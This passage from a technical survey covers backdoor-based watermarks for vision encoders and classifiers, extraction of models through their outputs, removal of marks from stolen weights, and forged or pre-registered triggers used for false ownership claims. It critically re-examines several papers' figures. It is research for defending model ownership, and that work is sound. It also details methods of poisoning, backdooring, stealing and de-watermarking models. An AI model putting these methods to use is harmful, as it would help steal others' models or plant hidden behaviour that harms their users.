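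The copier had frozen the encoder in those 19 tests. Lv and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of marked SimCLR and CLIP encoders, and the index stayed between 21.5 and 480.5. With CLIP and traffic signs, it rose from 5.9 with a frozen encoder to 100.7 after full fine-tuning. This rise may reflect higher accuracy, which went from 26.5% to 93.1%, rather than a stronger mark. A more accurate classifier gives clean batches nearly identical entropies, which makes the MAD smaller and the index larger.

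Accuracy fell by an average of 0.41 points. That average includes encoders trained with BYOL, which gained three to six points for reasons that Lv and colleagues could only guess at. The other encoders lost about 1.4 points on average and 5.7 at most.

### ArmSSL

SSL-WM's triggered images form a tight cluster, so DECREE can find the mark just as it finds an attacker's backdoor. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, DECREE flagged all 64 SSL-WM encoders. A copier who finds the mark can try to remove it. Jiang and colleagues designed ArmSSL to avoid such a cluster, and DECREE flagged only 8 of 64 ArmSSL encoders.

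The owner groups the unlabelled training images into clusters and picks one cluster as the source. From it, the owner selects 200 or 500 images and makes a triggered copy of each. Training then minimises

L_wm = average of |cos(e′(x), e′(x + t))|

over these pairs, so the trigger turns each embedding at a right angle to the original. Other terms pull the triggered images towards the centres of several other clusters and make their overall distribution resemble that of clean images. A final term keeps ordinary embeddings close to those of the clean encoder.

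The owner tests a suspect classifier by sending both versions of each image and comparing the confidence of its answers. The owner then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average drop in confidence is larger than a margin of 0.15 or 0.2, depending on the encoder, and claims the model if the p-value is below 0.05. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of image pairs in four tasks, and twenty pairs were enough in each.

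This requires more access than SSL-WM because the owner must compare confidence values, which a service that returns only labels doesn't provide. The queries also come from the encoder's own training images, so a traffic-sign service might receive pictures of aeroplanes. Lv and colleagues warn that a service might discard images unrelated to its task.

In the main test, ArmSSL identified all 64 copies and flagged none of 64 independently trained encoders. Some copies had frozen encoders, and others were fully fine-tuned. For the fully fine-tuned copies, the highest average p-value on any task was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Encoders pre-trained on ImageNet lost 1.13 points of accuracy on average, and those pre-trained on CIFAR-10 lost 0.25 to 0.61.

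The independent encoders were good controls because some shared the owner's training data and settings. Still, zero false positives in 64 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 4.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The tiny p-values do not lower this figure, because they show only that the drop in confidence is very unlikely to be an accident of which images the owner sent. They do not measure how often an independently trained model would show such a drop, and each independent model counts as only one observation when estimating that rate.

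### Other signals and other kinds of access

Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++ as a watermark, assuming a service that sells access to an encoder. They fixed the false positive rate at 1 in 10,000. With 0.2% of the training pairs poisoned, they detected the mark 90.31% of the time before CleanCLIP fine-tuning and 82.31% after it. With 0.3% poisoned, the rates were 98.54% and 97.12%, and with 1% both were above 99.8%. Adding noise or storing the weights at lower precision reduced detection less than CleanCLIP did.

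Measuring a false positive rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes thousands of negative examples. Liang and colleagues presumably counted images or queries rather than models, since training thousands of independent CLIP models would take an enormous amount of compute. If so, the rate measures how reliably one query distinguishes the models they tested, and is weak evidence of how likely the method is to wrongly accuse the maker of an unrelated model.

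*ActiveMark* (October 2025) and *RandMark* (March 2026) describe marks that place a message in a vision model's internal representations. The owner looks for this message and, unlike with an ordinary backdoor, does not need the model to give a wrong answer.

*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends marking to models that control robots. These models output movements, so a wrong output can be dangerous. The proposed scheme, GuardVLA, therefore separates the mark from the robot's normal behaviour. The owner hides a short secret message in the training images as a faint pattern and fine-tunes the model on them. To check a suspect model, the owner replaces its projector, which passes visual features to the language model, and the head that produces its actions. The replacement head outputs the probability that the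 model is marked instead of an action, so the robot does not move.

The owner trains the replacement parts to distinguish the marked model from a clean one and from one trained with random messages. An auditor needs access to the suspect model's internal modules, which someone who copied the model has little reason to grant. The message is also only six bits long, so there are 64 possible messages.

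| Scheme | Sign of a copy | What the owner must see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The trigger changes most labels | Labels | Share of labels that change |
| AWEncoder | The trigger changes few labels | Labels | Share of labels that change |
| SSL-WM | Triggered images get one label | Labels | Outlier index of the entropy |
| ArmSSL | The trigger lowers confidence | Confidence values | Paired t-test |
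| GuardVLA | The replacement head recognises the mark | Internal modules | Average probability |

### Marking a dataset

All these owners train the model themselves, or at least prepare it for release. Someone who publishes an image dataset has less control, because other people choose the network and the training method. The publisher can only alter some of the images, like an attacker who poisons training data.

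In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether such attacks could serve as marks. They first compared six attacks under the same conditions: SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder, BLTO and Noisy Alignment. BLTO optimises its trigger against a simulated victim, and Noisy Alignment joins a triggered picture to a picture of the target class.

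Dai and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, with "truck" as the target, and trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. They then repeated the test on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, with four of the attacks.

| Attack | Success rate on CIFAR-10 | Success rate on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13–39% | Near chance |
| CTRL | 10% with MoCo v2, 66% with BYOL, 93–98% with the others | Near chance |
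| PoisonedEncoder | About 10%, the level of chance | Not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | About 10%, the level of chance | Not tested |
| BLTO | 91–93% | About 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | 88–100% | About 85% with MoCo v2, near 100% with the others |

CorruptEncoder easily beat SSL-Backdoor when its inventors compared the two. Dai and colleagues attribute CorruptEncoder's failure here to the choice of target. PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder assume that the target class is absent from the pre-training images, so that the encoder can learn the class through the trigger. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of ordinary truck images, which interfere with the link between the trigger and the class. The result shows how much the two attacks depend on this assumption, but it is not a fair ranking of the six attacks.

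A dataset's owner cannot predict what classes other people will use, so Dai and colleagues dropped these two attacks. The other four link the trigger to a class in the dataset itself, so the owner only needs to know which images belong to that class.

### Measuring density

An owner could test a suspect by counting how often triggered images get the target label, but the suspect's classifier may not have that label. Dai and colleagues instead measure whether the trigger makes the model's outputs more alike. They take images from classes other than the target and compute

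S = average of cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of clean images

S′ = the same average for the triggered versions

Δ = S′ − S,

where yᵢ is the model's output for image i. If Δ is above a chosen threshold, the owner concludes that the model learned from the marked dataset.

The same formula works for three kinds of access. If the service returns embeddings, y is the embedding. If it returns a probability for each class, known as soft labels, y is the list of probabilities. If it returns only a class, known as a hard label, y is a list with 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Two hard labels have a cosine of 1 if they match and 0 if they differ, so S is the share of pairs with the same label.

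A backdoor can raise Δ even if it is too weak to change any prediction. Suppose that clean images of different classes have embeddings at right angles, so their cosine is 0, and that the trigger adds a little of the "truck" direction to each embedding. Each triggered embedding, of length 1, is then 0.92 of its own class's direction plus 0.4 of the truck direction. Every image is still much closer to its own class than to trucks, so the attack success rate is 0%. But any two triggered images of different classes now have a cosine of 0.4², or 0.16. An owner can detect this small shift by averaging over many images, although an attacker would need a shift large enough to move individual images across the boundary between classes.

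SSL-Backdoor had an attack success rate of about 13% on MoCo v2, barely above chance. In the watermark test, the marked MoCo v2 encoder had a Δ of 0.054 for embeddings, compared with at most 0.024 for the three unmarked MoCo v2 encoders.

This evidence can disappear with hard labels. Suppose a perfect ten-class classifier receives equal numbers of images from the nine classes other than "truck". Without the trigger, about 11.1% of pairs share a label. If the trigger makes the classifier label 20% of the images "truck", the share of matching pairs is 0.2² + 9 × (0.8 ÷ 9)², which is also 11.1%. Δ is zero even though a fifth of the answers have changed. An owner who could count the "truck" answers would notice the change.

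### Separating marked from unmarked models

For each mark, Dai and colleagues tested four encoders trained on the marked dataset, one per training method, and 12 trained on other datasets. An owner usually does not know which training method a suspect used, so one threshold has to work for all four methods. This requires the lowest score of a marked encoder to be above the highest score of an unmarked one. The table gives these two scores in that order, as 100 × Δ.

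| Mark and dataset | Embeddings | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 5.4 and 5.5 | 3.3 and 6.6 | 3.2 and 3.4 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 and 1.1 | 0.2 and 3.0 | 0.2 and 7.4 |
| BLTO, CIFAR-10 | 7.4 and 4.4 | 14.0 and 3.8 | 11.4 and 11.1 |
| Noisy Alignment, CIFAR-10 | 13.6 and 10.3 | 35.4 and 9.8 | −21.1 and 13.1 |
| BLTO, ImageNet100 | 11.0 and 11.9 | 6.3 and 7.9 | −20.2 and 10.4 |
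| Noisy Alignment, ImageNet100 | 14.4 and 4.7 | 19.3 and 8.3 | 0.4 and 2.0 |

Noisy Alignment separates the two groups on both datasets if the owner can see embeddings or soft labels. BLTO separates them on CIFAR-10, but barely when the owner sees only hard labels. CTRL fails on CIFAR-10 because it doesn't work with MoCo v2, though it works well with the other three training methods. On ImageNet100, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL leave almost no signal, and no marked model scores above 0.6. SSL-Backdoor's patch covers a much smaller share of a large photograph than of a small image, so the encoder has less to learn from.

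These figures are less favourable than Dai and colleagues' summary. They write that SSL-Backdoor keeps a clear margin with soft labels on CIFAR-10, but an unmarked model scored higher than the marked one with both MoCo v2 and SimSiam. For BLTO on ImageNet100, they recommend a threshold of 0.10 to 0.12 for embeddings. At 0.10, three of the 12 unmarked models would count as marked. At 0.12, none would, but the owner would miss one of the four marked models.

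The hard-label scores are also hard to reconcile with the attack results. If BLTO gives 90% of triggered images the same label, at least 81% of pairs must match and Δ should be around 0.7, but the published scores on CIFAR-10 are 0.11 to 0.17. Either the backdoor was much less effective on these classifiers, or Dai and colleagues computed the hard-label scores differently. One soft-label score for an unmarked model, −3.54, is probably a misprint, since Δ for probabilities cannot be below −1.

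The choice of unmarked models is a more important gap. All 12 were trained on datasets other than the marked one, so none learned from the same images without the marks. Part of a marked CIFAR-10 model's score could come from training on CIFAR-10 rather than from the mark. This is plausible with BLTO, because the trigger's maker optimises it on an encoder trained with similar images. Twelve models are also too few to rule out frequent errors. Even with no false positives among them, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 22%.

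### After fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders trained on marked CIFAR-10 for two other tasks, using clean images from STL-10 and ImageNette. The table gives the range of 100 × Δ for soft labels across the four training methods.

| Mark | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | ImageNette task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 3.3–6.0 | 2.4–9.6 | 2.2–20.1 |
| CTRL | 0.2–30.9 | 0.7–10.9 | 0.3–11.9 |
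| BLTO | 14.0–20.4 | 16.5–38.4 | 25.9–43.0 |
| Noisy Alignment | 35.4–83.9 | 27.8–83.4 | 33.2–67.9 |

BLTO's scores rose with every training method, while CTRL's fell sharply with the three methods where it had worked. Dai and colleagues think that fine-tuning preserves BLTO's trigger because the trigger is tied to features of the target class. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about TransTroj. But the table has no unmarked models fine-tuned for the same two tasks, so we cannot tell how much of BLTO's rise comes from the new task and how much from the mark.

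### The cost to the dataset

Training on marked images rarely reduced accuracy by more than about two points. The clear exception was SSL-Backdoor with SimSiam on ImageNet100, where downstream accuracy fell from 48.6% to 40.5%.

The marks differ more in how visible they are. Dai and colleagues measured this partly with SSIM, a score of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. CTRL scored at least 0.95 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, while BLTO scored 0.95 and 0.83, respectively. Noisy Alignment, the most reliable mark, scored 0.12 and 0.22 because each marked image is visibly two pictures joined together. Anyone who looks through the dataset could notice these images and delete them before training.

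## Copying a marked model and removing its mark

A thief who obtains an encoder's file gets the hidden response along with the owner's weights. The owner's trigger works on the copy exactly as on the original unless the thief changes the weights. A thief with only black-box access has to train a new network on the service's outputs, and that network starts without the mark.

Suppose the thief sends images x to the original encoder e and trains a copy c to minimise

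average of d(c(x), e(x)),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. A triggered image x + t enters this average only if the thief happens to send one. Ordinary queries never show the copy how the original treats triggered images, so the copy acquires the hidden response only if learning the ordinary answers happens to teach it. Fine-tuning leaves the trigger out too, but a fine-tuned network starts with the response and has to forget it.

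### Copying an encoder through its answers

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, published the first extraction attack on encoders trained without labels. A thief who wants to pay for few queries has few images to train on, and the copy suffers for it. Flipping or recolouring the images would stretch them further, but asking the service to embed every altered version would cost more. Contrastive training already makes an encoder give similar embeddings to an image and its altered versions, so the attack reuses the answer for the original image. It minimises a weighted sum of

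L₁ = average of d(c(x), e(x))

L₂ = average of d(c(x̃), e(x)),

where x̃ is an altered version of x. The thief pays for one query per image.

To copy CLIP, Liu and colleagues used 113,000 images, less than 0.03% of the number OpenAI had used, and trained for 53.9 hours on one graphics card. OpenAI's training took 432 hours on 592 cards. On four tasks, recognizing handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, classifiers built on the copy reached at least 93% of the accuracy of those built on CLIP. These tasks test little of the broad recognition that makes CLIP valuable. The researchers also copied the encoder of Clarifai, which sells embeddings, for $16. They had paid $931.60 to train and test the four classifiers through Clarifai's service.

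In 2023, Sha, He and colleagues, in *Can’t Steal?*, improved on this kind of matching with an attack called Cont-Steal. Their objection was that matching embeddings one at a time ignores how the embeddings of different images relate. Let uᵢ be the copy's embedding of one altered version of image i, and vᵢ the original's embedding of another. For each image in a batch, Cont-Steal minimises

ℓ(i) = −log [ exp(s(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) ÷ (A + B) ]

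A = Σ exp(s(uᵢ, vₖ)/τ), over every k

B = Σ exp(s(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ), over every k except i.

This loss is the same as SimCLR's, except that the stolen encoder supplies one of the two embeddings in each positive pair. The loss pulls the copy's embedding of an image towards the stolen encoder's embedding of the same image and pushes it away from both encoders' embeddings of other images.

The improvement is largest when the thief doesn't have the encoder's training images. When the thief used STL-10 images to copy a MoCo encoder trained on CIFAR-10, classifiers built on the copy and the original agreed on 84.1% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 47.9% for one-at-a-time matching. For a SimCLR encoder, the gain was about 21 points with STL-10 queries and 5.5 points with CIFAR-10 queries.

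Copying the SimCLR encoder took 0.62 hours and cost $11.83, while training it from scratch took 20 hours and cost $58.68. The $11.83 includes $10 for 10,000 queries. Because Cont-Steal sends altered images to the service, a thief who wanted to alter the images afresh in every training pass would have to pay for more queries.

A service can try to prevent copying by perturbing the embeddings it returns, but this also makes them less useful to paying customers. The strongest noise that Sha and colleagues tried cut the copy's accuracy from 72.9% to 41.0% and the original's from 73.4% to 9.8%. Rounding the embeddings reduced neither accuracy much. *BESA* (2025) describes an extraction attack that tries to recover the unperturbed embeddings from services with such defences.

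### What happens to the mark

Sha and colleagues also tested whether a copied encoder would keep the original's mark. They planted a BadEncoder backdoor in a SimCLR encoder as a watermark, then extracted the encoder with images from CIFAR-10, the dataset the owner had trained on. The last three columns give the share of triggered images that received the target label.

| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, copy | Trigger, original | Trigger, copy | Trigger, unmarked encoder |
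|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 76.9% | 99.8% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| STL-10 | 72.1% | 70.2% | 99.9% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| House numbers | 50.1% | 53.5% | 99.9% | 30.3% | 10.3% |
| Clothing | 85.7% | 81.3% | 99.9% | 6.1% | 9.9% |

The mark is gone on three tasks. An owner could not rely on the 30.3% on house numbers, which looks like a trace of the mark, because a clean encoder scored higher on that task in Jia and colleagues' tests.

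However, extraction does not always remove a backdoor. Han and colleagues' student network kept most of a BadEncoder backdoor when they trained it mainly to match embeddings. The two experiments used different losses, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The backdoor may also have survived because ordinary pictures with a bright corner partly set off a white-patch trigger and so pass some of the response to the copy, though neither group tested this.

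### Tying the mark to the main task

In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make a mark that a copy cannot avoid learning. A large network has enough spare capacity to learn its task with some neurons and a mark with others. When Yang, Chen and colleagues marked a classifier with abstract art, as Adi and colleagues had proposed, the art and the ordinary photographs activated different parts of the network. A thief's ordinary queries activate only the parts that do the task, so the copy may not learn the mark.

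DeepTracer therefore builds its trigger images from the task's own classes. The owner averages the features of each class, groups these averages into four clusters and picks the class nearest each cluster's centre, so that the four classes cover most of the feature space. For CIFAR-10, these classes were aeroplane, cat, horse and truck. The owner shrinks one photograph from each class, tiles the four into a single picture and labels it with the class that an unmarked model finds least likely, here "frog".

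Two extra loss terms then pull each image's output towards the centre of its labelled class and push it away from the other centres, so the outputs for tiled pictures end up among those for real frogs. Copies of the CIFAR-10 model labelled 82.3% of tiled pictures "frog" without these terms and 94.6% with them.

To choose pictures for later tests, the owner first extracts a practice copy of the model. The owner keeps pictures that the original and the practice copy label "frog" but an unmarked model does not, then selects the 2,000 on which the practice copy is most confident. This raised the share of test pictures that a separately extracted copy labelled "frog" to 98.75%. The owner claims ownership of a suspect model if it labels more than 20% of the pictures "frog".

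Yang and colleagues compared ten marks under several extraction attacks. The table shows six of the marks under Knockoff, an attack that chooses its queries from a large pool of public images. "Scores" means the service returned a probability for each class, and "labels" means it returned only the top class.

| Mark | Unmarked model, CIFAR-10 | Copy from scores, CIFAR-10 | Copy from labels, CIFAR-10 | Copy from scores, CIFAR-100 | Copy from labels, CIFAR-100 |
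|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 9.4% | 9.1% | 9.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Abstract art | 9.7% | 43.8% | 25.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Unrelated pictures | 18.6% | 56.9% | 47.2% | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| EWE | 0.9% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 2.0% | 92.2% | 36.2% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepTracer | 0% | 98.8% | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |

The BadNets patch disappears. EWE, an earlier attempt to entangle the mark with the task, was already weak in the original CIFAR-10 model, at 19.4%. MEA-Defender combines two classes instead of four, and its mark survives on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. DeepTracer is clearly the best of the group. It also works with labels alone, which matters because many services return only labels.

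The results are less reassuring for the most useful copies. When the thief queried with CIFAR-10 images and trained a DenseNet-161, the copy was 83.3% accurate, against 85.7% for the original, but its response to the mark fell to 42.3%. With TinyImageNet queries and the original's architecture, accuracy was 81.4% and the response was 99.85%. On ImageNet, the copies kept more than 99% of the response but were only 18% to 20% accurate, compared with 57% to 64% for the originals. Those copies are too inaccurate to be useful, so the ImageNet test is weak evidence that the mark would survive in a useful copy.

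Some high rates may not come from the mark. Under an attack that generates its own queries, one CIFAR-10 copy was 16.7% accurate and labelled 97.2% of the tiled pictures "frog". A network with accuracy so close to chance may label almost any picture "frog". Testing copies extracted from an unmarked original would show whether this happens, but the false-positive tests used independently trained models. The highest rate in those tests was 7.6%, for a model that carried a similar mark with different classes, so the 20% threshold leaves some margin.

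Yang and colleagues worked mostly with image classifiers and left encoders trained without labels to future work. In an older scheme for encoders, from 2022, the owner trains the encoder on a private extra task, such as recognising how far an image is rotated, in the hope that a copy's embeddings will show signs of this training. When Jiang and colleagues tested the scheme, it lowered accuracy by 14.9 points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 images removed the mark. The scheme also requires the owner to see the suspect model's embeddings.

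Jiang and colleagues treat extraction as a separate line of research and did not test their scheme, ArmSSL, against it. Like BadEncoder's trigger, ArmSSL's trigger is a pattern that ordinary queries lack, so there is little reason to expect an extracted copy to carry the mark.

### Removing a mark from stolen weights

Owners cannot assume that a mark will survive in a stolen model file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested eleven marking schemes on five datasets, using 55 marked models. They assumed that the thief has the model's weights and half of the test images but does not know the secret trigger images. They counted an attack only if it lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

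After ten epochs of fine-tuning, 19 of the 55 models gave the owner's label to fewer than 10% of the trigger pictures, and 36 gave it to fewer than 80%. When the thief trained a fresh network on the stolen model's outputs, 16 of the new networks fell below 10% and 26 fell below 80%. These counts would have been higher if the new networks had not lost so much accuracy on the two datasets with the most classes. Pruning the smallest weights pushed only seven models below 80%.

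How bad these results are depends on what the owner needs to prove. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 model marked with abstract art still gave the owner's label to 60% of the pictures, which is below a threshold of 80%. But if the owner drew the labels of 100 pictures at random, as in the earlier example, the chance that an unrelated model matches 60 or more is below 1 in 10³⁰, so 60 matches would still be overwhelming evidence of copying. This calculation doesn't apply if every trigger picture has the same label, because an unrelated model might also give many of them that label.

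Lee and colleagues then tested a thief who knows the marking scheme but still doesn't have the secret pictures. The thief trains an autoencoder, a network that redraws images, to produce imitation trigger pictures, which took 3 to 12 minutes per class. Fine-tuning on these imitations with random labels trains the model to ignore the real ones. One scheme, which marks a model with pictures unrelated to its task, had kept at least 92% of its response through ordinary fine-tuning on every dataset. Fine-tuning on the imitations cut this to 33% or less on four datasets, and to zero on the fifth once the researchers changed the mix of training images.

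A thief who runs the stolen model as a service can also leave the mark in place and hide it by returning random answers for pictures that look like triggers. In 38 of the 55 cases, the researchers could tell trigger pictures from normal ones at least 85% of the time.

Newer marks resist ordinary removal much better. DeepTracer's response in the original model never fell below 56.7% across four kinds of fine-tuning on three datasets. Pruning erased the mark only when the thief removed at least 90% of the weights, which ruined the model. A thief who knows the scheme can weaken the mark more. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on tiled pictures of random classes with random labels, the response dropped to a little over 40%. Using the right four classes lowered it to 27.1%, not far above the 20% threshold.

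In classifiers built on a marked encoder, the ArmSSL mark remained detectable after 85% of the weights were removed, but accuracy on traffic signs fell from 76% to 66% and the p-value rose to 0.0098. When the thief offered the encoder's embeddings directly, the ownership test failed at 85% removal, but the encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had dropped to 41%. The mark also remained detectable against an attacker who knew the method and the owner's images but had to guess the trigger. Jiang and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows everything, including the trigger, and trains the encoder to reverse the loss term that planted the mark. This removed the mark for traffic signs and house numbers but reduced accuracy by 20%. On the other tasks, the p-values came close to the limit of 0.05. The researchers conclude that the mark stays detectable as long as the model is usable, but this is hard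 to reconcile with the two tasks where it disappeared.

They call a fully informed attacker extremely improbable. But to test a suspect service, an owner has to send it the secret images with and without the trigger. A thief who logs queries and spots the pairs could work out the trigger by subtracting one image from the other, so the mark may no longer be secret after the owner's first test.

Attackers have also targeted marks entangled with the main task. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) introduces a removal attack, WRK, that exploits how individual trigger samples distort the boundaries between classes. The paper also proposes a mark that uses a whole class of trigger images instead of separate samples, and this mark kept a success rate of at least 70.15% under extraction combined with WRK. DeepTracer came out in the same month, and its tiled pictures might be vulnerable to this kind of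 attack. *SEW* (2026) cites two other removal methods, MIRA and Neural Dehydration. MIRA works by model inversion, and Neural Dehydration is designed for a thief with little data.

### The same tools for cleaning and stealing

Someone who downloads a backdoored encoder and a thief who steals a marked one both want to keep the encoder's output on a clean input x and remove its response to the triggered input x + t. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) attributes the weakness of such marks to their stealth, since keeping the model's behavior normal on clean inputs also leaves the mark open to targeted removal.

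Han and colleagues designed MIMIC to protect users, but a thief could also use it to remove an owner's mark. Its central step is to train a student model on a suspect encoder's outputs for clean images, which is model extraction by someone who already has the weights. MIMIC nearly eliminates a BadEncoder backdoor without lowering average accuracy, so it could work against an owner who planted BadEncoder as a mark. Trigger inversion could also help a thief. DECREE, which uses it to detect SSL-WM's mark, produces a rough copy of the trigger, and the thief could try to train the model to stop responding to it.

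Attackers can also use the methods that make a mark last. MEA-Defender is based on an earlier backdoor attack that combined features of two classes, and DeepTracer extends the idea to four. A malicious publisher could use DeepTracer's tiled pictures to plant a backdoor that would be as hard for users to remove as the mark is for thieves.

A mark that a thief can remove may still deter theft if removing it takes enough data or computing time. The data is not hard to get. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images removed the rotation mark, MIMIC needed 2,000, and the thief that Lee and colleagues simulated fine-tuned on half a test set and extra images from other public datasets. Computing time was not much of an obstacle either. Jiang and colleagues point out that their pruning attacks took two to three times as long as embedding the mark, but the relevant comparison is with training an encoder, which is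 the thief's alternative. Embedding took 4% to 8% of the total training time, so the attacks took roughly 12% to 18% of it, although they removed the mark only by ruining the model.

Lost accuracy is probably the better deterrent. A rival who wants to sell an encoder as good as the owner's cannot give up 20% of its accuracy, as the fully informed attacker on ArmSSL had to, but could easily accept the DenseNet copy's 2.4-point loss.

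Queries can also be expensive. Yang and colleagues needed about a million queries to extract a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 75% accurate. Sha and colleagues assume a price of $1 per thousand queries, so a million would cost $1,000, many times what they spent training a small encoder from scratch. Extraction makes economic sense against a model like CLIP, but nearly all the removal tests described here used models that would cost a thief less to train than to steal.

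## False ownership claims with planted or forged triggers

A thief who cannot remove an owner's mark can still dispute it by presenting a second trigger that works on the same model. A dishonest developer can also claim ownership of a model that someone else trained independently. A false claimant can plant a new mark in a stolen copy, construct inputs that make an existing model look marked, or register a trigger in advance that will also work on other people's models.

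### Planting a second mark

In *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, Boenisch (2020) describes overwriting, in which a thief adds a new watermark to a stolen model by training it on new trigger images. If both watermarks survive, the owner and the thief can each show a judge a working trigger. Sometimes the new watermark replaces the old one.

When both marks survive, the judge can ask each side for its own copy of the model and compare the two. The owner has a copy without the thief's mark, but every copy the thief has contains the owner's mark. The comparison fails if the thief has erased the owner's mark, because each side can then produce a copy with only its own mark.

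### Fitting a trigger to a finished model

A claimant can also leave the model alone and change the inputs. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a trigger set like the one Adi and colleagues had proposed. They then forged a second set. They took arbitrary pictures xᵢ, drew a random label yᵢ for each and searched for the noise nᵢ that minimises

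average of loss(f(xᵢ + 0.04nᵢ), yᵢ),

keeping the weights of the classifier f fixed. The factor 0.04 makes the noise hard to see. The search took about 100 seconds, or 5% of the original training time, and needed none of the training data. The classifier gave the assigned label to every forged picture, just as it did for the real trigger set.

Fine-tuning did not distinguish the real trigger pictures from the forged ones either. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-100, it gave the assigned label to 25.0% of the real pictures and 27.8% of the forged ones. For Caltech 101, the figures were 43.6% and 46.8%. An owner therefore cannot establish that a trigger is genuine by showing that it survived fine-tuning.

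Someone accused of copying can forge a trigger as a defence. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a public dataset whose owner has marked 10% of the images. The accused uses a detector to find the marked images. The detector was 90% accurate for BadNets patches and at least 99% accurate for five other marks. The accused then runs those images through the accused model to find the target label, and trains a small network to generate a different-looking trigger that gets the same answers from the model.

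Li and colleagues tested this on two datasets and two kinds of network. The original triggers succeeded 81% to 100% of the time and the forged ones 87% to 100%. When the model returned probabilities, both kinds of trigger passed the owner's statistical test easily. For one BadNets mark, both p-values were about 10⁻¹⁷³.

Both triggers also had p-values of 1 on clean models, as they should. But in nearly every test, the average change in the target's probability on these models was the same to two digits for both triggers. That would be surprising for two visibly different patterns, so these figures are weak evidence that the forged triggers have no effect on clean models.

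If the owner made their trigger before the accused model existed, its success is evidence that the model learned from the dataset, even if someone else can forge another trigger that works. Without a dated record, the judge cannot rule out that the owner fitted their trigger to the finished model, as a forger would.

### Registering a trigger that works on other models

A date does not help against a claimant who prepares the trigger before the other model exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed how to do this with adversarial perturbations, which often mislead models other than the one they were made for. The claimant trains a model g and several other models gᵢ on data similar to the victim's. The claimant then alters a picture x slightly, to x̂, to minimise

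loss(g(x̂), y) + average of loss(gᵢ(x̂), y),

where y is a wrong label. A picture that gets the same wrong label from many separately trained models will probably get it from a new one too. The claimant registers 100 such pictures, waits for a competitor to release a model, and accuses the competitor of theft.

Liu and colleagues used ten extra models for CIFAR-10 and changed no pixel by more than 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. The victim's model had a different design and training images. The table gives the percentage of trigger pictures that received the claimed label, both for the false claims and for honest use of five identification schemes.

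| Scheme | Honest trigger, independent models (highest) | Honest trigger, real copies (lowest) | False claim, independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures (Adi and colleagues) | 10.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | 1.8 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Trigger pictures disguised as ordinary ones | 23.0 | 100 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Fingerprint from adversarial pictures | 28.0 | 87.0 | 94.3 |

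DAWN returns wrong labels for a few of each customer's queries to a paid service, which marks copies made from the answers. A fingerprint identifies a model by its existing behaviour, so the owner does not have to alter it.

For three of the schemes, the false trigger worked better on an innocent model than the honest trigger did on the weakest real copy. A judge who set the threshold at the honest trigger's rate on that copy would accept these false claims. Liu and colleagues write that only the scheme with disguised pictures resisted at this threshold, but the false trigger for DAWN also fell short, with a rate of 69.3% against a threshold of 76%. At a more lenient threshold, halfway between the two honest rates, all five false claims succeeded.

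They also made trigger images from public face photographs and sent them to Amazon's Rekognition service. About 68% got the claimed label, enough to pass the strict threshold for all five schemes. The task had only two possible labels, which made a false claim easier, and one honest trigger already got the claimed label from an independent model 55% of the time.

The claimant does not need a very accurate model. A CIFAR-10 model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3% accuracy at the lenient threshold. Once the extra models were trained, making the pictures took 9 to 19 minutes. The attack needs data like the victim's, so it may not work against models trained on rare or private images.

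Some fingerprints compare two models' outputs without requiring a wrong answer. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked these with unusually easy pictures, which many models classify correctly with high confidence. Against the ModelDiff method, this reduced the average distance between a dog classifier and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models now appeared closer to the classifier than its copies did. The attack worked less well against another method, Zest, where independent models were still further away than real copies on average.

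### When a tiny p-value is not proof of copying

Suppose an owner sends 100 triggered images to a suspect model with ten classes, and 40 get the target label. If an unrelated model would give that label to each image with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of 40 or more hits is

Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 40 to 100,

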